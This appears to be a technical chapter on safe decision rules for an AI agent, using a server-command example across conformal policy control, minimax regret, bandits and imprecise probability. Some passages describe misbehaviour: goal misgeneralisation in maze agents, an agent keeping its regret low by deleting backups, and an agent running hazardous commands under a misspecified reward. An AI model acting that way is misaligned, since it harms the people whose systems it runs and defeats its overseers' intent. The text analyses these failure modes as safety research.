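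The old log still contains information about the new policy. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the same probability for the new one. Then

expected loss under π = expected value under π₀ of [π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] × loss.

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying by it replaces the old probability of each action with the new one. In the example, each fast command in the log gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and each slow one a weight of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

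Ryan Tibshirani and coauthors brought this weighting into conformal prediction in 2019. Gibbs and Candès point out that it works only if the distribution of outcomes for a given case stays the same after the shift, and if the ratio is known or very accurately estimated. The ratio is hard to estimate that well when the world changes, but an agent can usually calculate it between two of its own policies.

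Weighting also changes what a clean record can certify. Conformal risk control assumes the largest possible loss, B, for the next case. In the weighted version, the next case may also have the largest weight, w_max, so the risk estimate becomes

(Σ wᵢℓᵢ + w_max B)/(Σ wᵢ + w_max).

All losses in the log are 0, B is 1, the weights add up to 1,000 and w_max is 10. The result is 10/1,010, or about 0.01, which is about ten times the 1/1,001 for the old policy. The log contains only ten fast commands, so it provides little information about them.

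### Conformal policy control

A developer could estimate the risk of many new policies in this way and pick the boldest one that looks safe, but this would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. Drew Prinster and coauthors address this problem in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start from a safe baseline policy π₀ and an optimised policy π, which can come from any training method, and blend them by capping their ratio at a number β:

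π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π(a|x), β π₀(a|x)).

The blend is the baseline when β is very small and the optimised policy when β is very large. The method starts from the smallest β, increases it while the weighted risk estimate stays at or below the tolerated risk α, and uses the last value that passed.

With a tolerated risk of 0.005, the server agent can raise β to about 4.8, which lets it choose the fast command for about 5% of jobs. At 0.01 it can adopt the new policy in full, and at 0.001 it has to stay almost exactly at the baseline's rate of 1%.

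The agent can follow the blended policy by rejection sampling. It draws a command from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), and draws again if the command is rejected. Here it accepts every slow command and about 48% of the fast ones. A language model can do the same with whole answers, because computing the acceptance probability requires only the drawn answer's probability under each policy, not a sum over all possible answers. When β is small, rejection sampling wastes fewer draws if the proposals come from the baseline instead.

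The theorem has several conditions. The baseline's true risk must be at most α, and losses must lie between 0 and B. Every action that is possible under one policy must be possible under the others, since the log has no information about actions that the baseline never takes. The baseline must also pass the calibration test. Finally, the chosen β must be stable, meaning that exchanging one calibration case for another changes it by at most a fraction s on average. Under these conditions,

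expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s.

The last term matters when the tolerated risk is small. If α is 0.005, B is 1 and s is 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, three times the intended limit. A single harmful fast command in the server log would cut the permitted share of fast commands from 5% to about 2.5%. When harms are rare, β can therefore be sensitive to individual cases.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute once the data come from several rounds of changing policies. The experiments instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The guarantee holds on average over situations, and only if the mix of situations stays the same. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends recalibrating or monitoring for shifts if that mix may change.

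### What the experiments on policy control found

The first experiment tested a companion method for losses that can rise as a system becomes more cautious, which standard conformal risk control does not allow. The researchers split medical answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share. The method starts with the strictest filter, tries looser ones in turn, and stops before the first that fails. Over 25 random splits of the data, it kept the average share of false claims at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often far more.

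The second experiment used policy control on a learning system that chose which examples to label next in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The researchers marked some examples as off limits and tolerated a violation rate of 0.2. The method kept to this rate while prediction errors fell, in some cases lower than without control.

The third was a simulated version of biomolecular design, in which a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols and a test function scored them. Without control, more than 80% of the proposals soon became infeasible, meaning they broke the rules for valid sequences. Policy control kept this rate near the chosen limit. With limits above 0.6, the final designs were slightly better than without control, probably because the search wasted fewer evaluations. In a further test on optimising a function with unknown constraints,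 policy control kept violations well below a limit of 0.4, while a standard method exceeded it at every setting the researchers tried.

Limits of 0.2 to 0.6 are reasonable in these tasks because an infeasible sequence wastes an evaluation but harms nobody. They are far too high for a server agent. At a limit of 0.001, the agent would need a much longer log before it could depart noticeably from its baseline.

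### Harm compared with doing nothing

The methods so far count every bad outcome as a loss, whether or not the agent caused it. A doctor may care more about patients who would have been fine without treatment. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% equally. Treating everyone improves the average outcome but harms four people in ten. Jin and Egami instead look for a treatment rule with

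P(the rule treats the person, and treatment makes the outcome worse) ≤ α.

Harm is hard to detect because nobody observes the same person both with and without treatment. When outcomes are either good or bad, though, the data can rule out harm for some people. A treated person who did well was not harmed, and an untreated person who did badly could not have been made worse by treatment. Jin and Egami use observable stand-ins of this kind for harm, and calibrate on the people for whom the stand-in is most informative. For each new person, they compute a conformal p-value, which is small when the person's score looks unlike those of people whom treatment might harm. Their rule is to treat the person only if the p-value is at most α.

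In a randomised experiment, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any outcome model, as long as the new person comes from the same population. With observational data, it holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the analyst correctly models either who received the treatment or how outcomes depend on the treatment. Simulations supported the guarantee, as did an application to AI conversations designed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

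Like the earlier limit on hazardous commands, this limit can be met by a rule that harms a large share of the people it treats, as long as it treats few. Jin and Egami note that with α at 0.05, treating a random 5% of people also satisfies the guarantee, so the value of their rule depends on how many people it can treat under the same limit. They prove that with enough data and a consistent outcome model, no rule can do better without more information about how each person's two possible outcomes are related.

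### Evaluating a policy over many steps

The reweighting examples so far each involve a single decision. When an agent takes many steps, the likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action in one 100-step task. The weight of that task is then 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If each action is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few records can therefore determine the whole estimate, a problem known as the curse of horizon.

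*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by reweighting short segments. It aims to construct an interval that contains a policy's return, the sum of its future rewards discounted by a factor d per step. The method adds up the rewards the old policy received over k steps and estimates the rest with a learned model. It then samples segments according to their weights and calibrates the interval on them.

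The resulting coverage is no longer free of modelling assumptions. With enough calibration data, it is at least

1 − α − (average error in the weights)/2 − √(2L dᵏ W),

where W measures how far the model's distribution of returns is from the true one, and L is the highest density that the true distribution can have. A larger k makes the last term smaller because the model fills in less, but it also brings back long products of ratios, which are harder to estimate.

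In two simulated environments, with k from 1 to 5, the intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage, while intervals taken directly from the learned model had less. The method also came close to 90% on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. The new policies in these tests were similar to the old ones. In one test, the chance of moving between two states changed from 0.4 to 0.5.

In the two simulated environments, the discount factor d was 0.8. A reward 50 steps ahead therefore counts about 1/70,000 as much as an immediate one, so a disaster late in a long task would hardly affect the return that the interval covers.

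## Minimax regret

The conformal controller keeps an agent's average loss near a chosen limit but does not measure how much useful work the agent gives up to stay there. Regret measures this, and minimax regret methods keep it as small as possible in the worst environment.

### Two rules for a single decision

Suppose the server agent has only the payoff table, with no log or hazard estimates. Under the max-min rule, also called maximin, the agent refuses, as it did earlier when the prediction set contained both labels. Maximin goes back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1950.

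In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed comparing each payoff with the best one available in the same situation. The best payoff is 10 if the command is benign and 0 if it is hazardous, which gives these regrets:

| Choice | Regret if benign | Regret if hazardous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ask a person | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that minimizes its largest regret asks.

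*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains why planners of power grids and flood defences often prefer minimax regret. If every option does badly in one scenario, maximin compares the options only in that scenario, even if the choice makes almost no difference there. Suppose the server's disk might fail, with a payoff of −199 if the agent is acting at the time and −200 otherwise. A maximin agent now runs the command, because doing so gains one point if the disk fails. The largest regrets are unchanged, so the minimax regret agent still asks.

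Neither calculation uses the log. To use it, the designer can compare rules that assign an action to every possible log, judging each rule by its largest expected regret over all hazard rates. Under one such rule, the agent acts if less than about 3% of 1,000 logged commands were hazardous, refuses if more than 58% were, and asks otherwise. It therefore acts if all 1,000 were harmless. If the commands are independent, the rule's largest expected regret is only about 0.1, because the agent is likely to choose wrongly only when the true rate is near a cut-off, where a mistake adds little regret.

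A designer who chose this rule in advance might not want to follow it after seeing the log. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, compare this to a regulator that publishes an approval rule for drugs and then rejects a drug that satisfies it. A Bayesian's plan and later decisions agree, but minimax regret has no standard version for use after the data arrive. Applying Bayes' rule to every possible prior does not help. If every state could have produced the data, the resulting posteriors again include every possible distribution, and the agent has learned nothing. (Minimax rules also match Bayesian rules with a "least favourable" prior, which bears on whether they are really free of priors.)

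### Options that matter without being chosen

Suppose the server agent gets a fourth option, an emergency repair with a payoff of −20 if the command is benign and 20 if it is hazardous. The best payoff in the hazardous case rises from 0 to 20, so the other options' regrets there rise by 20. The largest regrets are now 120 for acting, 25 for asking, 20 for refusing and 30 for the repair. The agent switches from asking to refusing, even though the payoffs of those two options haven't changed and it doesn't choose the repair. If it compared the options in pairs, asking would still beat each of the other three.

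This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a new option should not change the choice unless the agent picks the new option. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three of four actions, but when one of the three is removed, only one of the other two remains acceptable. No fixed ranking of the actions can produce these choices. Maximin avoids the problem because an option's worst payoff does not depend on the other options.

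Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could exploit this when a planner chooses between their projects. It could also be dangerous if an AI system drafts its own list of options. If we add to the original table a reckless shortcut that is worth 200 if the command is benign and −200 if it is hazardous, the largest regrets become 190 for acting, 193 for asking, and 200 for both refusing and the shortcut, so the agent now runs the command.

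Defenders of minimax regret can reply that every rule without probabilities must give something up. Savage proved in 1954 that a decision maker who satisfies a set of plausible axioms must act as if maximizing expected utility under some probabilities. Jörg Stoye later gave eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. They include a weaker form of independence, under which a new option cannot change the choice if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes another look better. For example, adding a repair worth −20 or −1 would not change the choice.

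But the repair and the shortcut are each the best option in one of the two cases, so the weaker axiom does not exclude them. The designer can prevent such effects by fixing the comparison options in advance. The list of scenarios needs the same care. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner who avoids arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up relying on a few equally arbitrary scenarios.

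### Exponential weights

An agent that makes many decisions can learn which policies do well. The exponential-weights algorithm, also called Hedge, does this without assuming that the losses follow any pattern. The agent has N policies, each with a loss between 0 and 1 on every command. It gives policy i the weight

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the policy's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. For each command it draws a policy at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

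The proof in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at N. If the agent's expected loss on a command is ℓ, the update multiplies W by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/2). After T commands with a total expected loss of L_agent, therefore,

W ≤ N exp(−ηL_agent + η²T/2).

But W is at least the weight of the best policy, exp(−ηL_best). Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

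L_agent − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln N/T), where it equals √(2T ln N). The average regret per command therefore shrinks to zero as T grows, for any sequence of losses. No algorithm can guarantee much lower regret, because if all losses are coin flips, every algorithm has an expected loss of T/2, while the best of many policies has an expected loss about √(½T ln N) lower.

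Suppose the server agent chooses between always acting, always asking and always refusing, with payoffs rescaled so that 10 becomes a loss of 0 and −100 a loss of 1. For 1,000 commands, the learning rate η is 0.047 and the regret is at most 47, or about 5,200 on the original scale. If all 1,000 commands are harmless, the actual regret is about 18. The agent earns about 8,000, where always acting would have earned 10,000, and its probability of acting ends at 77.4%. If the next command is hazardous, with the full loss of 1 for acting, that probability drops only to 76.7%, because the learning rate is low and the algorithm is designed for good long-run averages.

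The update also requires knowing the loss of every policy, including those the agent did not follow, but when the agent refuses a command, nobody may ever find out whether it was hazardous. A variant called EXP3 needs only the loss of the chosen option. It divides that loss by the probability of choosing the option, which makes the estimates right on average. Its bound is larger by a factor of √N, and for the three options and 1,000 commands it is about 8,900 on the original scale, almost the most the agent could earn. EXP3 also has to keep running commands to find out how dangerous they are.

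### When the environment responds

The textbook's proof treats the losses as fixed before the first command, whatever the agent does. On a real server, earlier commands affect later losses. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that ordinary regret then loses much of its meaning. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss at step t after the actions x₁ to xₜ. For a comparison action y, ordinary regret is

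Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y).

The second sum describes an impossible situation, in which the agent takes y at every step but the environment reacts as if it had taken its real actions. An agent can therefore keep its regret low by making the alternatives look bad. For example, if it deletes the backups on the first day and every option has a loss of 1 from then on, its ordinary regret stops growing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret against an adversary that adapts.

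Arora and colleagues replace it with policy regret,

Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y),

which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by taking y from the start. This is a more meaningful measure, but no algorithm can keep it low against every adaptive opponent. The proof takes one step. The opponent finds the agent's most likely first action, and sets every later loss to 1 if the agent takes that action and to 0 if it does not. With three options, the agent takes the doomed action with a probability of at least one third, so its expected loss over T steps is at least (T − 1)/3. Starting with either of the other two would have cost nothing. The ordinary regret in this example is zero. This is a trap, and some regret from traps is unavoidable.

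If the opponent remembers only the last m actions, the agent can limit policy regret by repeating each action for a batch of steps and treating the batch as a single decision. Earlier batches affect only the first m steps of each new batch, so their effect is small when batches are long enough. For a choice between a fixed number of options, policy regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3). This method would work for an overloaded server that recovers after a few quiet minutes, but not for deleted backups.

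### Long tasks against a hidden opponent

Long tasks can be hard to learn even if the environment resets after each one. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study an agent that completes K tasks of H steps each, while an opponent whose moves it cannot see also affects what happens. They prove that, in the worst case, regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight is at least of the order of

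min(√(2^H K), K).

The example works like a combination lock. At each of H steps the agent chooses between two actions, and it receives the high reward only if all H choices are right. The opponent scrambles what the agent sees along the way, so the agent gets no hint that part of its sequence is correct and has to search among 2^H sequences. A 20-step task has about a million sequences, and regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks until the agent has completed roughly that many. A 100-step task has about 10^30 sequences.

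Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, trace the difficulty of adversarial decision making to mixtures of environments. An opponent that switches at random between environments presents the agent with a mixture of them. In a simple choice between options with unknown rewards, this mixture is another problem of the same kind. But when the environments have several states and steps, their mixture is generally not another environment of that kind, and it can be exponentially harder to learn.

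Tian and colleagues therefore use a weaker comparison, the value that the best policy could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Regret against this value can be kept to the order of K^(2/3). Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, improved this to √K, up to logarithmic factors. Their result also holds for a stronger comparison, in which the worst case covers only what the opponent actually did in some task. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite the exponential lower bound as a reason to measure regret against a worst-case value, as infra-Bayesian learning does. The drawback is that if the worst opponent could make every task fail, an agent that fails every task has no regret by this measure.

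### Regret in a changing world

Comparing the agent with one fixed option also makes little sense if the best option changes. If commands are safe in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon, always acting on them and always refusing them both do badly. Dynamic regret instead compares the agent with the best option at each step.

Keeping dynamic regret low requires a limit on how much the world changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, take the largest change in any option's expected reward at each step and add these changes up. If the total is at most V, the lowest worst-case dynamic regret for N options is of the order of

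(NV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of N. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the agent never catches up.

The rate reflects a tradeoff in how long to keep old observations, which reduce noise but may be out of date. In the hardest case, one option is slightly better than the others for a while, and then another option, chosen at random, becomes the best just before the agent could have identified the first. Besbes and colleagues come close to the best possible rate by restarting EXP3 from scratch at regular intervals. With three options, a V of 3 and 10,000 commands, the agent would restart about every 330 commands. Leaving out constant factors, the formula gives a regret of about 0.1 per command, or 11 on the original payoff scale, which is more than a harmless command earns. With a million commands, the regret per command falls to about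 2.3 on the same scale. In simulations with two options and a fixed V, regret grew as about T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

The restart interval depends on V, which a designer rarely knows. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves that no single policy can match the rates of policies that know V across every value of V, even when rewards contain no noise. Exploration is still necessary without noise, because an option can improve while nobody is trying it. The server agent would therefore occasionally have to run a kind of command that was hazardous the last time.

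### Minimax regret in training

A developer can also use minimax regret to train an agent before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies it to goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. One example is a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

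Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mix of situations. Let α be the share of situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal (here, the corner) call for different behaviour. If scores run from 0 to 1, a policy that always follows the proxy scores at most α below the best average. Training that stops within ε of the best average can end with such a policy if α ≤ ε. If instead the policy's largest regret over all situations is at most ε, its average score is guaranteed, without any prior over situations, to stay within ε of the best under any later mix of the same situations.

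Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training mazes that distinguished the goals, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and then tested the agents only on such mazes.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
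| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The regret-based methods give the agent more practice on mazes where its estimated regret is high. One method stores and replays such mazes, and another, ACCEL, also edits them to create similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced the intended behaviour at a share of 1%. When the researchers computed the best possible score for each maze exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three environments, even at a share of 1 in 100,000.

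In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the best possible score. The researchers' general-purpose estimate was the highest score the agent had ever reached in that maze. If the agent has never done well in a maze, this estimate is too low, so the maze appears to offer little room for improvement. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The methods also cannot replay a situation that never occurs in training, unless their edits happen to create it.

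Maximin training is not a safe substitute for minimax regret training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can also lead to goal misgeneralisation when even the best policy scores low in some situations. In a maze where the cheese is out of reach, for example, every policy scores zero, so all policies have the same worst-case score and maximin gives no reason to prefer one to another.

### Low regret and safety

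The theorem assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations that distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be misspecified in these situations. If the reward leaves out a harm, low regret can make the agent more dangerous.

Suppose a developer rewards the server agent only for finished jobs, with 10 for acting, 7 for asking and 0 for refusing, whether or not the command is hazardous. Acting has zero regret in every case. An agent with an average regret of at most 0.1 can ask about no more than one command in 30, because each question has a regret of 3. If 100 of 1,000 commands are hazardous, the agent runs at least 67 of those 100, and a tighter regret bound would make it run more.

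Even if the reward accounts for the harm, a regret bound only limits how much worse a policy does than the policies it is compared with. It limits the harm only if those policies include one that is known to be safe.

Suppose the loss is 1 if the agent runs a hazardous command and 0 otherwise. Always refusing has a total loss of 0, so with the three policies from before, the exponential-weights bound limits the expected number of hazardous commands run to 47 in 1,000. A higher learning rate gives a much better limit. The square of a loss between 0 and 1 is never larger than the loss itself, which lets the proof replace the term ηT/2 with ηL_agent/2. Setting η to 1 then gives

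L_agent ≤ 2(L_best + ln N),

or about 2.2 hazardous commands, no matter how long the agent runs. But this loss gives no credit for useful work, and the agent must still learn after each refusal whether the command would have been hazardous. If a single command can destroy the only backups, even 2.2 is too many.

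## Imprecise probability and worst-case expectation

Basic minimax regret uses no probabilities, so the server agent would treat a command that is almost certainly harmless the same as one that is probably hazardous if their payoff tables were identical. Imprecise probability lets the agent use partial knowledge of the odds without choosing a single probability.

### Credal sets and betting prices

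The credal set that replaces the agent's single prior is usually closed and convex, so it includes its boundary and any weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have complete and precise beliefs. For an uncertain payoff f and a credal set P,

lower expectation of f = the minimum of E_p(f) over all p in P,

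and the upper expectation is the maximum. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When data arrive, the agent updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule.

In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as betting prices. The lower expectation is the highest price the agent would pay for a payoff, and the upper expectation is the lowest price it would accept to sell it. For a Bayesian the two prices are the same. Suppose a contract pays 100 if the next command is hazardous. A Bayesian who puts the probability at 0.05 buys the contract for anything under 5 and sells it for anything over 5. An agent that knows only that the probability is between 0 and 0.1 pays nothing for the contract and sells it for no less than 10, so it does not trade at prices in between.

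Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example is the standard argument for allowing such a gap. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet below pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

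Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No single distribution can explain both preferences if people maximize their expected payoff, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins in both III and IV. But someone who compares bets by their lowest possible chance of winning will make both choices. People might also choose this way for other reasons, such as suspecting that whoever offers the bets has rigged the urn. Some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than researchers once thought.

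Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences fit this rule. If a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, there is a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of distributions such that the person prefers f to g exactly when

min E_p(u(f)) > min E_p(u(g)), with both minima over p in C.

Two of the axioms differ from those behind expected utility. One weakens the independence condition, so mixing two options with a third has to preserve their ranking only if the third has a certain outcome. The other is a preference for hedging, under which tossing a coin between two equally good options is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest possible chance of winning is 0 for a bet on blue and for a bet on yellow, but a coin toss between the two bets wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of blue to yellow.

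The set C in this theorem describes a person's preferences, and the axioms do not ensure that it contains the true distribution. A safety guarantee requires C to contain that distribution, so the designer has to build C from something other than preferences.

### The imprecise beta model

Walley proposed a way to build the set from data in 1996. His imprecise Dirichlet model handles any number of categories, and with two categories, such as harmless and hazardous, it becomes the imprecise beta model. It uses every Beta(st, s(1 − t)) prior with t between 0 and 1, for a fixed s. Before any data, the probability of a hazard can be anything between 0 and 1. After n commands of which h were hazardous, it lies between

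h/(n + s) and (h + s)/(n + s).

With s = 2, a log of 1,000 harmless commands puts the probability that the next command is hazardous between 0 and 2/1,002, or about 0.002. The worst expected payoff is then 9.8 for acting and 7.0 for asking, so the agent acts. If a hazardous command had a payoff of −100,000, the agent would need a log of about 67,000 harmless commands before acting, twice as many as the Beta(1, 1) agent.

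The agent learns more slowly when s is larger, because s is the number of harmless commands needed to lower the upper probability of a hazard from 1 to 1/2. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2, according to *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021). Either value excludes priors that change slowly with evidence, such as the earlier Beta(1, 999,999), for which s is a million. Setting s to a million would include that prior, but the upper probability would still be 0.999 after 1,000 harmless commands.

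Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, found that s = 2 can be too low for rare disasters. In their example, a system has four redundant components. Of 36 recorded failures, 35 affected one component and one affected two. The analyst's prior upper limit on the share of failures that affect all four was 0.005. With s = 2, this limit fell below 0.0003 after the 36 failures. They considered that far too fast a drop for an event that could easily be absent from 36 failures. Letting s range from 1 to 10 gave a limit of about 0.001. With s = 10, the server agent facing a loss of 100,000 would need about 333,000 harmless commands.

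A more serious problem arises if the log can be wrong. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proves that if there is always some chance that the log records a hazardous command as harmless, the upper probability of a hazard stays at 1 however long the log gets.

The reason is that the credal set includes priors that put almost all their probability on hazard rates near 1. With a perfect log, a single harmless command rules out a hazard rate of exactly 1. But if the monitor labels even one in a million hazardous commands as harmless, a hazard rate of 1 could have produced the whole log. The chance of it doing so is 1 in 10^6,000, but some priors in the set favor high hazard rates strongly enough to outweigh even that. Such a small error rate would hardly affect the conclusions drawn from a single Beta(1,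 1) prior. To learn anything from the log, the designer has to exclude the most extreme priors, which requires an assumption about the hazard rate.

An agent that allows every possible prior learns nothing even from a perfect log, as with minimax regret. If the server agent considers only hazard rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but allows any prior weight on each, the hazard probability ranges from 0.001 to 0.1 both before and after the log. A log of 1,000 harmless commands has a probability of about 10^−46 at the higher rate, yet the worst-case agent would still ask about every command forever. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia. One proposed remedy is to drop priors under which the data were extremely unlikely, much as the Bayesian guardrail drops theories with a low posterior. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by requiring an expert to state some beliefs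 first.

### Three decision rules

An agent with a credal set still needs a rule for choosing an action. The rule in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is to choose the action with the highest lower expectation.

If the hazard probability is between 0 and 0.1, the lower expectations are −1 for acting, 5.8 for asking and 0 for refusing, so the agent asks. If the probability is between 0 and 0.6, the lower expectations are −56, −0.2 and 0, so the agent refuses. In the second case, the expected value of asking ranges from −0.2 to 7. The agent gives up the possible gain because it considers only the worst distribution in the set.

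Two other rules are less pessimistic. Under maximality, which Walley favoured, the agent rejects an action only if some other action has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Under E-admissibility, a rule of the philosopher Isaac Levi, the agent keeps an action if it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

| Hazard probability | Worst-case expectation | Maximality | E-admissibility |
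|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.002 | Act | Act | Act |
| 0 to 0.1 | Ask | Act or ask | Act or ask |
| 0 to 0.6 | Refuse | Act, ask or refuse | Act, ask or refuse |

Only the worst-case rule gives a unique choice in all three rows, though it can produce exact ties in other cases. With the widest range, the other two rules permit the agent to run a command that may well be hazardous.

Maximality and E-admissibility agree here, but maximality can permit more options. Suppose nobody is available to ask, and the agent can run part of the command, for a payoff of 1 if it is benign and −20 if it is hazardous. The partial run is not the best option at any hazard probability between 0 and 0.6, because running the full command is better when the probability is low and refusing is better when it is high. E-admissibility therefore rules it out. Maximality permits it, because neither alternative is better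 at every probability in that range. The partial run is still a poor choice, because running the full command with probability 1/8 and otherwise refusing has a higher expected payoff at every hazard probability.

Jon Williamson, a philosopher who defends precise probabilities, regards the lack of a unique choice as paralysis. Defenders of imprecise probability reply that some options are incomparable, and that a model of belief should be able to represent this. That may be a good answer for a person, but a program still has to select an action. If the designer lets it choose freely among the permitted actions, any safety claim has to hold for the worst of them.

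### Missing probability in universal agents

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies worst-case expectation to AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every computable environment. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. As a result, the agent's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1.

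Researchers have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and receives no further reward, but Wyeth and Hutter interpret it as ignorance. Their credal set contains every distribution that assigns the missing probability to possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a form of expectation for non-additive probabilities, equals the lowest expected utility over this set.

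If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the agent values each policy as the usual AIXI does. The two can differ if zero is not a possible reward. In one example, a safe policy gets a reward of 1 per step, while a risky policy gets 2 per step but has a 50% chance at each step that the environment stops before giving the reward. The first step's reward has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If stopping means death, with zero reward from then on, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. If stopping means that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the worst-case agent prefers it.

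In this example, pessimism makes the agent bolder because its list of outcomes leaves out the bad one. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. The approach has the technical advantage that an algorithm can approximate the worst-case value from below under fairly general conditions. But it applies only to the missing probability, and the rest of the agent's beliefs still depend on AIXI's universal prior.

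### When learning makes beliefs less precise

A credal set can get wider when the agent learns something, an effect called dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated event X has an unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1. The agent learns only whether the two match, meaning that the coin landed heads and X happened, or the coin landed tails and X did not.

Whatever q is, the probability of a match is

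q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

The probability of heads given a match is therefore (q/2)/(1/2) = q. The agent assigned heads a probability of exactly one half before the report, but after hearing of a match it can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1. If the report is instead that there was no match, the probability of heads is 1 − q, which has the same range.

A match would be strong evidence for heads if the agent knew that q was 0.9, and strong evidence for tails if it knew that q was 0.1. It knows neither, so it cannot tell which outcome the report supports. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2010 that if the agent knows its probability will range from 0 to 1 whatever it hears, it should not start at one half. Defenders point out that every member of the credal set still updates sensibly. The member with q = 0.9 moves to 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch, which average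 to its starting value of one half. The two reports also lead to different sets of distributions, even though the ranges are the same. Bradley and Steele examine whether a different update rule or a restriction on credal sets could avoid the effect in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*.

Dilation can harm an agent that acts on the worst case. Suppose a bet pays 10 on heads and loses 5 on tails. Its expected value is 2.5 before the report, but its lower expectation is −5 after either report, so the agent then declines it. The agent would therefore pay up to 2.5 to avoid hearing the report, whereas a Bayesian never expects to lose by receiving free information.

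### Abandoned plans and rectangular sets

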